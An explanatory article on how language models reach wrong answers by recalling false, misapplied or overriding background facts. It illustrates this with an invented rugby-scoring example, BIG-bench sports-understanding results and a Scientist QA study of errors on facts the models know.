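# Retrieved-knowledge errors in language-model reasoning: how recalled background facts lead to wrong conclusions

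## What is a retrieved-knowledge error?

A retrieved-knowledge error is a wrong answer that a language model gives because it relied on recalled background knowledge that fits the topic but is false, misapplied or not decisive. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and the training adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. A trained model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because its weights hold that fact in some form. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can recall in this way, without documents or search.

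"Retrieved" here means recalled from the model's weights. Engineers also use "retrieval" to mean fetching web pages or files for the model to read, but errors in those sources are a different problem.

Basic training does not verify the information a model stores in its weights. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) points out that developers optimise models to produce coherent text that suits its context, and that the training material mixes accurate statements with inaccuracies and fiction, with no explicit mechanism for telling them apart.

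### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning trace is one sampled chain of thought. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, describe this process in two steps. For a question $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ first samples a trace, $\hat{c} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, and then samples an answer given both the question and the trace, $\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{c})$. Because the trace is sampled, the model can recall different facts in two runs on the same question. Because the answer is conditioned on the trace, a claim the model writes in the trace can influence its answer whether or not the claim is true.

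In some models the user can switch this reasoning on or off. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used three such models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B) to study recall. The weights are the same in both modes, so a difference in the answers cannot come from a difference in stored knowledge. The questions were closed-book, so the model had to answer from its weights alone. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Recalling related facts on the way to an answer is thus ordinary and often useful, but it can lead to a wrong answer when the recalled fact is the wrong one to use.

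### The definition, with an invented example

Suppose someone asks a model how many points a rugby league side scores from three tries, all converted. (The example and all the model answers to it are invented.) Rugby has two codes, league and union, which share much of their vocabulary. In both, a player scores a try by grounding the ball beyond the opponents' line, and a conversion is the kick at goal that follows. European Rugby League's *Laws of the game* (2017) gives 4 points for a try and 2 for a conversion, so the side scores 3 × (4 + 2) = 18 points. In union, a try is worth 5 points and a conversion 2, according to World Rugby's *8 Scoring*. A model that recalls the union value for a try calculates 3 × (5 + 2) correctly but gets the wrong answer, 21.

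This answer meets all three conditions in the definition. First, the model relied on knowledge that is not in the prompt, since the question gives no point values. Second, the knowledge fits the topic. A try is worth five points in one form of rugby, so a reader who half knows the game would accept the value. Fit is a matter of degree, but it makes these errors hard to spot. Third, relying on the recalled value made the answer wrong. Replacing 5 with 4 and keeping the rest of the working gives the correct total, 18.

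The answer of 21 comes from a misapplied fact, which is true of a different entity, sport or field from the one in question. If the model had instead recalled that a league try is worth 6 points, it would have answered 24. That error would be false recall, because a try isn't worth 6 points in either rugby league or rugby union.

A misapplied fact can be hard to tell from a false one. When reasoning about rugby league, a model might write "a try is worth five points", which is true of rugby union, or "a league try is worth five points", which is false. Either counts as a misapplied fact if the value belongs to a close neighbour, here rugby union, and the model plausibly took it from there. The sentence alone can't always support that judgement about where the value came from.

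If the question instead says that the match is played under a trial rule in which each try counts for 3 points, the right total is 3 × (3 + 2) = 15. A model that still counts 4 points per try gets 18, the correct answer to the original question. This error is called override, in which a recalled rule or solution that usually holds outweighs a detail of the question that makes it wrong. The detail that determines which answer is correct, here the trial rule, is called the decisive constraint.

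The correct answer to a question can depend on a constraint that the question doesn't state. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They report that many models recommend walking. That is generally sensible advice for 50 metres, but a person who wants their car washed has to bring it along.

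### Other ways to arrive at 21

A model could have reached a wrong total of 21 on the original league question in several ways, only one of which is clearly a retrieved-knowledge error.

| What happened | Working | Where a repair would start |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalled union's try value | 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 | The recalled fact |
| The model slipped in the arithmetic | 3 × (4 + 2) = 21 | The sum |
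| The model misread "league" as "union" | 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 | The reading of the question |
| The user supplied a faulty scoring sheet | 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 | The document |
| The model had no value to recall and guessed 5 | 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 | The missing knowledge |

Someone who sees only "21" cannot tell these rows apart. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, discusses the similar case of a calculation that uses a looked-up value. If nothing supports the value, the repair starts with its source, but if the value is right and the calculation is wrong, the repair starts with the inference. A score based only on final answers does not show which repair is needed.

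Even missing knowledge is less simple than the table suggests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but fails to recall (lost keys). In the paper's example, a model is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to name Oasis may never have stored the fact, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail when the question is reversed. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates wrong answers from a model whose weights don't contain the right answer from those given by a model that has the required knowledge.

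A retrieved-knowledge error can occur whether or not the model has stored the correct fact. A model with no stored points value for a rugby league try might use the rugby union value instead. It would then be misapplying relevant recalled knowledge, just like a model that stored both values and picked the wrong one. A guess that isn't based on recalled knowledge falls outside the definition. Known-fact errors are the narrower class in which the model answers the main question wrongly although it correctly answers every related probe question, such as "How many points is a try worth in rugby league?"

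A reader can spot the arithmetic slip from the trace, but can't tell the other four rows of the table apart if the trace contains only the line of working they share. The trace also may not reflect what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the rationales models write can mislead, and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

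Gekhman and colleagues replaced the traces of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. Part of a trace's effect on the answer therefore does not depend on the words in it, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a wrong answer to a recalled fact. The definition requires that the recalled fact made the difference, and Yu and colleagues hold that establishing this requires changing the premise and observing what happens to the answer.

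### When a false fact does no harm

A model answering the original league question, with no trial rule, might recall that a try is worth 5 points and a conversion 1. Both values are wrong for league, but the mistakes cancel, and 3 × (5 + 1) gives the correct 18. The recall is false, but this is not a retrieved-knowledge error because the answer is right. The model would also get the right total for any other number of converted tries, but not if a kicker missed a conversion. For three tries and two conversions, it would answer 17 instead of 16.

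Real traces often contain a false fact and still end in a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash, extracted the facts that each trace introduced, and used a model with web search to check each fact. Among traces with at least one false fact, 26.4% ended in a correct answer on SimpleQA-Verified, and 32.2% did on EntityQuestions, a dataset built from fixed question templates. In some of these traces, the false fact may have been irrelevant to the question, such as a wrong birthplace in a trace about a person's career. In others, the model may have reached its answer by a route that did not depend on the false fact. The percentages do not separate these possibilities, but they do show that counting false facts in traces is different from counting the wrong answers those facts caused.

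### The place of the category among hallucinations

A language model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes hallucination as the generation of plausible but nonfactual content. Most retrieved-knowledge errors are hallucinations under any broad definition, but the common taxonomies sort outputs mainly by what they conflict with, while a retrieved-knowledge error is defined by how it arises.

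The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) restates the distinction between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. The invented 21 and 24 are factuality hallucinations because both misstate a league score. The 18 is a faithfulness hallucination because it uses the real value of a league try and contradicts the question by ignoring the trial rule. The taxonomy therefore puts the 18 in a different category from the 21 and 24, even though the model relied on something it recalled in all three cases.

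*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) similarly objects that the split conflates the source of an error with the criterion for judging it. It proposes distinguishing intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which come from a gap in knowledge. Override still fits this scheme poorly, because it contradicts the input but comes from something the model knows.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts how the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed. Researchers first used the terms for particular text-generation tasks. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) then redefined an extrinsic hallucination as a response unsupported by the training text the model can be expected to have seen, and treated hallucination as separate from factuality. Under this definition, if a model learned from a mistaken web page that a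 league try is worth 6 points, its answer of 24 would be false but would seem not to count as a hallucination, because the training data supports it. The same answer would count if every page gave the right value and the model recalled it wrongly, but both cases are retrieved-knowledge errors.

Finer taxonomies come closer to the division into false recall, misapplied fact and override. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eleven types, three of which roughly match these categories in turn. A factual recall error is a single incorrect fact. A factual inference error covers confusion between people, periods or events, but also omitted details and causes and effects in the wrong order. Contradiction with input content is the visible result of override.

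These distinctions can be hard to draw from the text alone. Xu and colleagues trained a model to identify the type of hallucination in a passage, and its overall accuracy on their own test set was 83%. But its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, was only 35.9 for factual recall errors and 26.9 for factual inference errors. The model often labeled both types of error as correct text, and it also confused them with each other.

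In work on mathematical reasoning, the error type closest to the misapplied fact is what *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls domain inconsistency, a step that uses a statement or theory valid in other domains or cases but not in the present one. *PRMBench* classes it as a special type of counterfactual step, which is a step that contradicts the established truth. False recall would also count as a counterfactual step. Another type, the missing prerequisite, covers reasoning that leaves out a necessary condition, which is close to what happens when a model overlooks a decisive constraint. Song and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, made their examples by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct text. Their taxonomies therefore show that people can describe and construct such errors, but not how often models make them unprompted.

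Other authors distinguish faults of knowledge from faults of logic. The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes factual hallucinations to missing or incorrect knowledge, while its logic-based hallucinations can consist of true statements combined through bad inference or a poor grasp of context. A misapplied fact could well count as a failure of logic under this definition, since a try in rugby union really is worth 5 points, whereas Xu and colleagues would classify the confusion under factuality. The term "reasoning hallucination" does not fit neatly into either category. According to *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), Sun and colleagues apply it to traces that are logically coherent but factually incorrect, and so lead to persuasive but faulty conclusions. False recall fits that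 description well. Hu and colleagues' term, "inference misalignment", suits override better because it refers to a mismatch between the answer that the prompt supports and the answer that strong learned associations favour.

Yu and colleagues' scheme is the most useful of these for the rugby example, because it records where a trace first goes wrong. It separates unsupported premises from invalid inferences, and it checks separately whether the answer agrees with the visible reasoning. The 21 that came from union's try value has a bad premise but a valid inference, and it fully agrees with its trace. The 21 that came from the slip has good premises but a bad inference. To test the scheme, two members of the team independently labelled the same 48 full traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.65 for unsupported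 premises, the category that would include most retrieved-knowledge errors.

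## How do models confuse one sport with another?

The rugby example in the previous section was invented, but researchers have tested models on a task where a similar mistake is easy to observe. The task, sports understanding, is part of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The model has to classify just under a thousand sentences, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line", as plausible or implausible. This one is plausible because Murray plays basketball, where a player who makes all his free throws is perfect from the line. An implausible sentence pairs an athlete with something that happens in another sport. *SportQA* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Tom Brady, an American football player, throwing a touchdown in the Champions League Final, a soccer match.

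### Two facts and a comparison

The sentence about Murray doesn't mention basketball. To judge it, a model has to recall the athlete's sport, $s_1$, and the action's sport, $s_2$, then answer yes if and only if $s_1 = s_2$. The comparison is easy, but an error in either recalled fact can make the answer wrong.

If a sentence is plausible, the player's sport and the action's sport are the same, so a model that gets either one wrong will see a mismatch and answer no. For example, a model might take "the line" to be the line of scrimmage, where plays in American football begin. It would then validly conclude that a basketball player doesn't perform the action.

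If a sentence is implausible because the athlete and the action belong to different sports, getting one sport wrong changes the verdict only when the wrong sport happens to match the other one. *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) prints two traces in which PaLM-62B, a Google model, assigns the "back shoulder fade" to basketball, although it is a pass in American football. Given "Deandre Ayton hit the back shoulder fade in the Superbowl", the model matched the fade to Ayton, who does play basketball, and wrongly answered yes. It also ignored the word "Superbowl", the name of American football's championship game. Given "Bryce Harper hit the back shoulder fade", it contrasted basketball with Harper's sport, baseball, and correctly answered no. Only the Ayton answer is a retrieved-knowledge error, because only there did the false recall lead to a wrong conclusion.

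### What PaLM gained by naming the sports

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put a few worked examples before each question and varied the examples' content. The test sentences, all about real athletes, stayed the same.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy of PaLM-62B |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 71.08% |
| With a chain of thought naming both sports | 93.67% |
| The same, with the word ACTIVITY in place of the action | 92.11% |
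| The same, with the word PERSON in place of the athlete | 86.12% |
| The same, with invented names and activities | 79.72% |
| The same, with the word SPORT in place of the sport | 64.59% |
| The same, with the wrong sport | 46.02% |

On the 980 sentences that Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used, the rise in accuracy from 71.08% to 93.67% means that errors fell from about 283 to about 62. A handful of examples can't have supplied the facts for 980 sentences, so PaLM must have stored many facts that it failed to use when it answered directly.

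The rows with placeholders help show where the gain comes from. A model can copy the athlete and the action from the question, but it has to recall the sport. When the examples used the placeholder SPORT, PaLM copied it. For a sentence about Norman Powell committing a blocking foul, it wrote that Powell plays "SPORT1" and that the foul belongs to "SPORT2", and it answered no, although Powell plays basketball and the foul is a basketball foul. Sentences in the form of reasoning were evidently not enough, and the model did worse with them than with no reasoning at all.

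In the invented-names condition, the examples used a made-up player, Adair Foster, and treated juggling paper cups as part of basketball. Accuracy was still higher than without reasoning, but most of the gain disappeared, possibly because such examples show the form of the answer but give a poor idea of what kind of fact to recall.

Naming the sports seems to have helped most with uncommon actions. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used the number of Google results for an action as a rough measure of how common it is. They compared the full chain of thought with a bare version that said only whether both parts belonged to the same sport. The actions averaged 68,000 results in cases where only the full version led to the right answer, and about 3.6 million where only the bare version did.

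### Natural errors and provoked ones

With ordinary, accurate examples in the prompt, PaLM still made mistakes about both athletes and actions. Asked whether Patrick Kane could have caught a screen pass, it wrote: "Patrick Kane is a hockey player. Catching the screen pass is part of hockey." Kane does play ice hockey, but a screen pass is a short throw in American football. Ice hockey also has screens, in which an attacker blocks the goaltender's view. The model may have misapplied that fact, but the trace doesn't show whether it did.

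For the sentence "A.J. Green converted the double play", PaLM instead got the player's sport wrong. It correctly placed the double play in baseball but wrote that Green is a baseball player, while the task most likely means the A.J. Green who was a receiver in American football. In both cases, the model assigned the player and the action to the same sport and answered yes.

The sport in one half may influence the sport the model assigns to the other half. A model conditions each sentence of a trace on what it has already written, which could explain the Kane error. But Green's sport comes first in his trace, so the influence there would have to come from the words "double play" in the question. A few printed examples can't establish either effect.

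Other traces in the appendix come from prompts that the researchers deliberately corrupted. In the wrong-sport condition, the worked examples contained statements such as "Jamal Murray is a soccer player". PaLM then wrote that Kyle Tucker, a baseball player, plays basketball, and added, "Launching a triple is part of American football, not basketball." In baseball, a triple is a hit that takes the batter to third base. PaLM named the wrong sport for both the player and the action, but because the two sports differed, it answered no, which matched the answer key.

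In that trace, the model imitates the false examples in its prompt, so the trace can't show how often PaLM would assign a baseball term to American football without them. The 46.02% accuracy in this condition, below the 50% expected from random guessing, likewise measures how well bad examples can mislead the model.

A model can also identify both sports correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, which is a fault of logic. In another altered condition, where the examples mixed several formats of reasoning, PaLM wrote that Robert Woods is a football player and that killing the powerplay is part of hockey, but still answered yes.

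Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh chose even the traces from ordinary prompts to contrast with the answers from altered prompts. The traces illustrate kinds of error, but because they aren't a random sample, they don't show which kinds are more common.

### Words and names that belong to several sports

The answer key labels the sentence "Kyle Tucker launched a triple" implausible. Given ordinary examples, PaLM generated the reasoning that Tucker is a baseball player and that launching a triple is part of baseball. Both statements are true, but the resulting answer of yes counted as an error. The task's creators were probably thinking of basketball, where commentators also call a three-point shot a triple.

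Many sporting terms are used in more than one sport. "Football" means soccer in most of the world and American football in the United States. A "screen" is a legal block in basketball, a type of pass in American football and an obstructed view in ice hockey. Basketball has free-throw lines, ice hockey has blue lines and American football has a line of scrimmage. Players go out of bounds in both basketball and American football, but the answer key marks "ran out of bounds" wrong for three different basketball players. PaLM accepted all three sentences, as many readers would.

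The word "football" can make a faulty comparison look sound. In the mixed-format condition, PaLM judged the sentence "Oscar took the snap" by reasoning, "Oscar is a football player. Taking the snap is part of football." Oscar is a Brazilian soccer player, and the snap starts a play in American football, so both statements are true only if "football" changes meaning between them. With ordinary examples, the model avoided this ambiguity by writing "soccer" and "American football", and it answered correctly.

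People's names are ambiguous in the same way. PaLM accepted "Pedro struck out the side", which means that a baseball pitcher got three batters out on strikes in one inning. A baseball fan would think of the pitcher Pedro Martínez and agree. The answer in the key is no, presumably because it refers to the Spanish soccer player known as Pedro. Nothing in the sentence identifies him, and the action suggests a baseball player instead.

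Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh list ten errors from the ordinary prompt beside the outputs of the wrong-sport condition. At least five of these answers are defensible and may not be errors: the three about running out of bounds, the one about the triple and the one about Pedro.

A clearer test would first establish which meanings of a name a model knows, then ask a question that fits only one of them. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) does this by separating knowing the possible readings of an ambiguous name from applying the right one to answer a specific question. A model may know that "apple" can be a fruit or a company, but it still has to pick the company when asked for the founding year. The study also checks whether a model that has answered "Apple was founded in 1976" stays consistent with that answer. The BIG-bench task doesn't first check which meanings a model knows, so when PaLM takes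 Pedro for a baseball player, we can't tell whether it also knew of the soccer player.

### From matching names to applying rules

Models soon came close to a perfect score on the original task. With chain of thought, OpenAI's Codex reached 98.2% in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's experiments, and the larger PaLM-540B reached 95.4%. The Papers with Code leaderboard *Common Sense Reasoning on BIG-bench (Sports Understanding)* lists Google's PaLM 2 (2023) at 98% with chain of thought and 90.8% without. A model that scores 98% gets about 20 sentences wrong. The answer key contains many disputable verdicts, so the last few points may reflect agreement with the key as much as knowledge of sport.

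Xia and colleagues objected that matching names to activities is a superficial test of understanding. Their *SportQA* has 70,592 multiple-choice questions on three levels. The first level covers facts and history, the second covers rules and tactics in 35 sports, and the third covers match situations in six sports. Experienced athletes wrote the third-level questions from angles that coaches proposed. With five worked examples and chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 85.63% on the first level and 78.82% on the second. On the hardest third-level questions, which have several parts, it scored 23.01%, compared with 91.84% for student-athletes who specialised in that sport.

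Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SPORTU*, added expert explanations to 900 of the third-level questions. GPT-4o did best, scoring 71.00% when it had five worked examples and reasoned before answering. Without the reasoning it scored 70.78%, so reasoning added only 0.22 points, compared with more than 22 points for PaLM on the BIG-bench task. The difference makes sense if the hard part of these questions is working out which rules apply to a situation and how they combine, rather than recalling one fact per phrase as in the BIG-bench task.

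*SPORTU* also has questions about slow-motion video. On the hard questions, about fouls and technical errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 52.57% to 39.32% when it had to give its reasons first. Xia and colleagues found that incorrect or hallucinated reasoning often influenced the final answer. However, models can also misread the video, so a wrong reason in this test may not be a wrongly recalled fact.

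*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old sports task with 200 multi-part questions from *SportQA*'s third level. GPT-4o scored 25.0%, and two models built for longer reasoning did little better, with o3-mini at its high setting scoring 26.5% and DeepSeek R1 29.0%. Extra reasoning evidently helps much more with counting objects in a long list, a task on which o3-mini scored 90.0% and GPT-4o 6.5%.

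These scores are low partly because one mistake in any part of a question makes the whole answer wrong. Each main question comes with sub-questions, and any part can have several correct options. If a question has three parts and a model's chances on them are independent, an overall score of 29% corresponds to about 66% per part, since $0.66^3 \approx 0.29$. This per-part score is not far from the scores in *SPORTU*. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

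### Why the newer tests don't count confusions

None of these studies reports how often models confuse one sport with another. For *SportQA*, Xia and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers from each level and grouped them by type of error. On the first two levels, "deficiency in conceptual understanding" accounted for 40% of the errors, and the rest were misuse of known information or inaccurate factual recall. Applying a basketball rule to volleyball could count as any of the three. In *SPORTU*'s analysis of 3,920 wrong video answers, most errors came from misunderstanding the question. For instance, models that were asked why an action was a foul replied that there was no foul.

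The way the questions are built also hides such confusions. Many of *SportQA*'s second-level questions name the sport, and their automatically generated wrong options come from a library for that sport. A model that recalled the tennis rule when asked about table tennis would often not find the tennis answer among the options, so it would have to choose something else, and its error would count as an ordinary mistake.

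A test could measure this confusion directly by asking the same question about two similar sports, such as how many points a try is worth in rugby league and in rugby union, and including each sport's answer among the options for the other. If a model chose the other sport's answer much more often than the remaining wrong options, that would be good evidence that it had misapplied a fact. Probe questions would then show whether the model knew the right rule.

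## Do models make these errors about facts they know?

A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact it needed or because it misused a fact it knew. To separate these cases, Hu and colleagues built Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions that each ask a model to tell two similar scientists apart. They asked the models separately about the facts that decide each question. In most of the model settings they tested, more than half of the errors were on questions where the model had the deciding facts right.

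### Two scientists and one decisive fact

The questions come from structured profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, which list details such as awards, education and occupations. Hu and colleagues removed the names, used software to score how similar each pair of profiles was, and kept the most similar pairs. They lowered the scores of pairs that looked alike only because one profile was nearly empty. For each remaining pair, Google's Gemini wrote a paragraph meant to fit both scientists, then added one fact that rules out one of them. Hu and colleagues used ChatGPT to screen out faulty questions and dropped another 33 after a final proofreading.

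In one question, a paragraph describes either Edward Witten or Albert Einstein. The person is a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein received it, so the answer is Witten.

Every question has two probe questions, one per scientist. In this example, they are "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. The correct answers are yes for Einstein, which rules him out, and no for Witten, which confirms that he fits. The model gets each probe in a separate conversation, so it can't see its other answers.

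Hu and colleagues asked the main question in two ways, with web search and other tools switched off. In the names-only condition, the prompt contains only the two names and the question, so the model has to recall the rest. In the profiles-in-context condition, the prompt also contains both profiles, which include the decisive fact.

| Model and setting | Names-only errors | Profiles-in-context errors |
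|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 699 (23.90%) | 5 (0.17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 182 (6.22%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 1,089 (37.23%) | 99 (3.38%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 309 (10.56%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 73 (2.50%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 92 (3.15%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 344 (11.76%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 300 (10.26%) | 0 |

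When the prompt includes the profiles, the errors almost disappear. The models can evidently follow the paragraph, handle the word "never" and compare two people when given the facts. Most of the errors they make when given only names must therefore come from failing to recall the facts or to use them. The exception is DeepSeek without reasoning, which still made 99 errors with the profiles that missing facts can't explain.

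The names-only rates are for pairs of scientists that Hu and colleagues chose because the two are easy to confuse, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model mixes up two scientists in ordinary use.

More thinking cut Claude's and DeepSeek's errors by more than two thirds, but GPT-5.2's by only an eighth. Gemini made 19 more errors at high effort than at low effort. That rise could be chance, since it is about one and a half standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. It is safer to conclude only that extra thinking did not visibly help Gemini, which had few errors to remove.

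"Low" also means different things for different models. Only DeepSeek's lower setting turns reasoning off, while the other models use whatever their developers offer as low effort. Hu, Tong and colleagues include an instruction on the test's project page to give only a name and a confidence score, with no reasoning steps. A model that does no hidden reasoning therefore has to recall and compare the facts in a single step. PaLM had the same difficulty when it judged sports sentences without first naming the sports.

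### Counting the known-fact errors

Claude at low effort answered both probes correctly for 2,233 of the 2,925 questions, but it still got 424 of those questions wrong. It made 266 errors on the 667 questions where it answered only one probe correctly, and 9 errors on the 25 where it answered neither correctly. So 424 of its 699 errors (60.66%) were known-fact errors, meaning errors on questions where it answered both probes correctly.

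| Model and setting | Both probes right | Known-fact errors | Error rate when both probes are right | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, low | 2,233 | 424 | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude, high | 2,523 | 66 | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 1,741 | 600 | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 2,319 | 140 | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini, low | 2,841 | 57 | 2.01% | 78.08% |
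| Gemini, high | 2,859 | 74 | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 2,502 | 198 | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 2,546 | 159 | 6.25% | 53.00% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Gemini has the highest share of known-fact errors, around 80%, although it rarely goes wrong when it knows the facts. Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

$$P(\text{both right} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{both right}) \times P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{error})}$$

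For Gemini at low effort, this share is 0.0201 × 0.9713 / 0.0250, or about 0.78. Gemini got both probes right on all but 84 questions, so it had few chances to make other kinds of error. On those 84 it made 16 errors, a rate of 19%, which is more than nine times its rate on the rest. If knowing the facts had made no difference, about 97% of its errors would have been known-fact errors. A high share can therefore just mean that a model knows a lot. The error rate when both probes are right better measures how often a model fails to use what it knows, and it is highest by a wide margin for DeepSeek without reasoning.

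Models probably ignore the decisive fact even more often than that rate suggests, because a model that ignored it and picked at random between the two options would still be right half the time. DeepSeek without reasoning got both probes right on only 62% of the questions it answered correctly, so many of those answers must rest on something other than the two facts.

Extra thinking reduced known-fact errors more than other errors. Claude's known-fact errors fell by 84%, from 424 to 66, while its other errors fell by 58%, from 275 to 116. This would be expected if reasoning gives the model a chance to recall the decisive fact before it commits to a name. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures whether models favour reliable sources, found a similar pattern. All the models it tested could identify the better sources when asked separately, yet they were still misled by the worst ones, even when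 told to ignore them. This gap was considerably smaller in reasoning models, and absent in some.

### What a correct probe answer shows

Blind guessing explains very little of the models' success on the two yes-or-no probes. Two correct answers alone are weak evidence of knowledge, since a model can get them right by luck. But one probe calls for yes and the other for no, so a model that guesses blindly at both is as likely to get both wrong as both right, even if it favours one answer. Gemini never got both wrong. Claude at low effort did so only 25 times, so blind guessing should account for roughly 25 of its 2,233 double successes.

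Partial luck, where a model knows one fact and guesses the other correctly, is harder to rule out. For example, it might know that Witten has no Nobel Prize but guess that Einstein has one. It matters less if the model knows about Einstein and answers no for Witten by default, because the fact about Einstein is enough to settle the question.

The errors on questions with one correct probe fit this reasoning. In all eight settings, models erred more often when they missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than when they missed the other fact. For Gemini at high effort, the error rate was 40% on the 40 questions where it missed the ruling-out fact and 8% on the 26 where it missed the other.

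A correct probe answer can also be fragile. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weights model that made 453 known-fact errors on Scientist QA. They asked the model each main question six more times and scored the probes more strictly, using the probability the model gave to "yes". For each fact, they divided the odds of "yes" for the scientist it is true of by the odds of "yes" for the other scientist, which cancels out any general bias toward "yes". They converted each ratio $r$ to a score of $r/(1+r)$ and averaged the scores if a question had several facts.

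Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for Einstein and 0.4 for Witten. If it picks the more likely answer each time, it gets both probes right. The odds of "yes" are 1.5 and 0.67, their ratio is 2.25, and the score is about 0.69. Tong and colleagues counted the knowledge as available only if the score was above 0.75, so this model would not qualify.

Of Llama's 453 known-fact errors, 258 (57%) passed the stricter test and recurred in at least five of the six repeats, so they were stable mistakes about facts the model clearly knew. Another 118 (26%) passed the test but recurred only two to four times, with the model's answer varying between the two names. In 66 cases (15%), it was doubtful that the model knew the fact. The remaining 11 fitted none of these groups. The 57% figure may not hold for Claude or GPT-5.2, which are far more capable, but some of their known-fact errors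 are probably also unstable answers or the result of lucky guesses on the knowledge probes.

Probes can also underestimate what a model knows. A model that gives the same answer to both probes seems to have no basis for choosing between the scientists, yet the models chose correctly in 59% to 81% of such cases, depending on the setting. Either they had knowledge that the probes missed, or something else in the description pointed to the right person.

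### Could the question itself be at fault?

The description doesn't always fit both scientists equally well, as it should. One printed question gives a choice between Einstein and Ahmed Zewail, a chemist who died in 2016. The decisive fact is that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Zewail did, so the answer is Einstein. But the description also includes the Great Immigrants Award, which seems to date from this century, and Einstein died in 1955. For a model that has learned these dates, they are a sensible reason to doubt Einstein, even if it answers both probes correctly.

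This worry also applies to the profiles-in-context condition. Gemini wrote the descriptions for pairs drawn from the same profiles, so an odd detail will usually appear in the profile as well. Some of the drop in errors may therefore come from the profiles supporting doubtful details, such as the award attributed to Einstein, rather than supplying the decisive fact.

A detail can be true of both people and still lead a model to favour one of them. Tong and colleagues had Llama write about each scientist's awards, education and so on. For questions Llama had answered incorrectly, it mentioned a given detail from the question in 41% of its texts about one scientist and 8% of those about the other. Hu and colleagues think this kind of association causes the errors, and they trace it to how often facts appear together in training data. However, a test did not find that models simply prefer the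 more famous scientist.

Models answered the same ten questions wrongly in all eight settings. Five are about where someone studied, three about an award, one about an occupation and one about a political office. Hu and colleagues take these as signs that different models share the same misleading associations. That may be right, but mistakes in the answer key would produce the same agreement. The profiles come from Wikipedia-linked data, where a missing degree or prize doesn't prove that the scientist never received it. Ten questions are too few to affect the totals, but they are poor evidence for shared associations until someone checks them against other sources.

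Gemini helped write the questions, which mainly affects comparisons between models. It worked from the profiles but selected the decisive fact and the wording. Its selections may have leaned towards facts it stores well or phrasing it processes easily, which could partly explain its low error rate. Hu and colleagues advise caution about rankings that involve Gemini. ChatGPT's role in the screening could have helped GPT-5.2 in a similar way.

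Comparisons within a model are much safer because they use the same questions. For instance, the gap between names-only and profiles-in-context results can't be explained by Gemini writing easier questions for itself. If Gemini did have an advantage, its 57 known-fact errors at low effort are more surprising.

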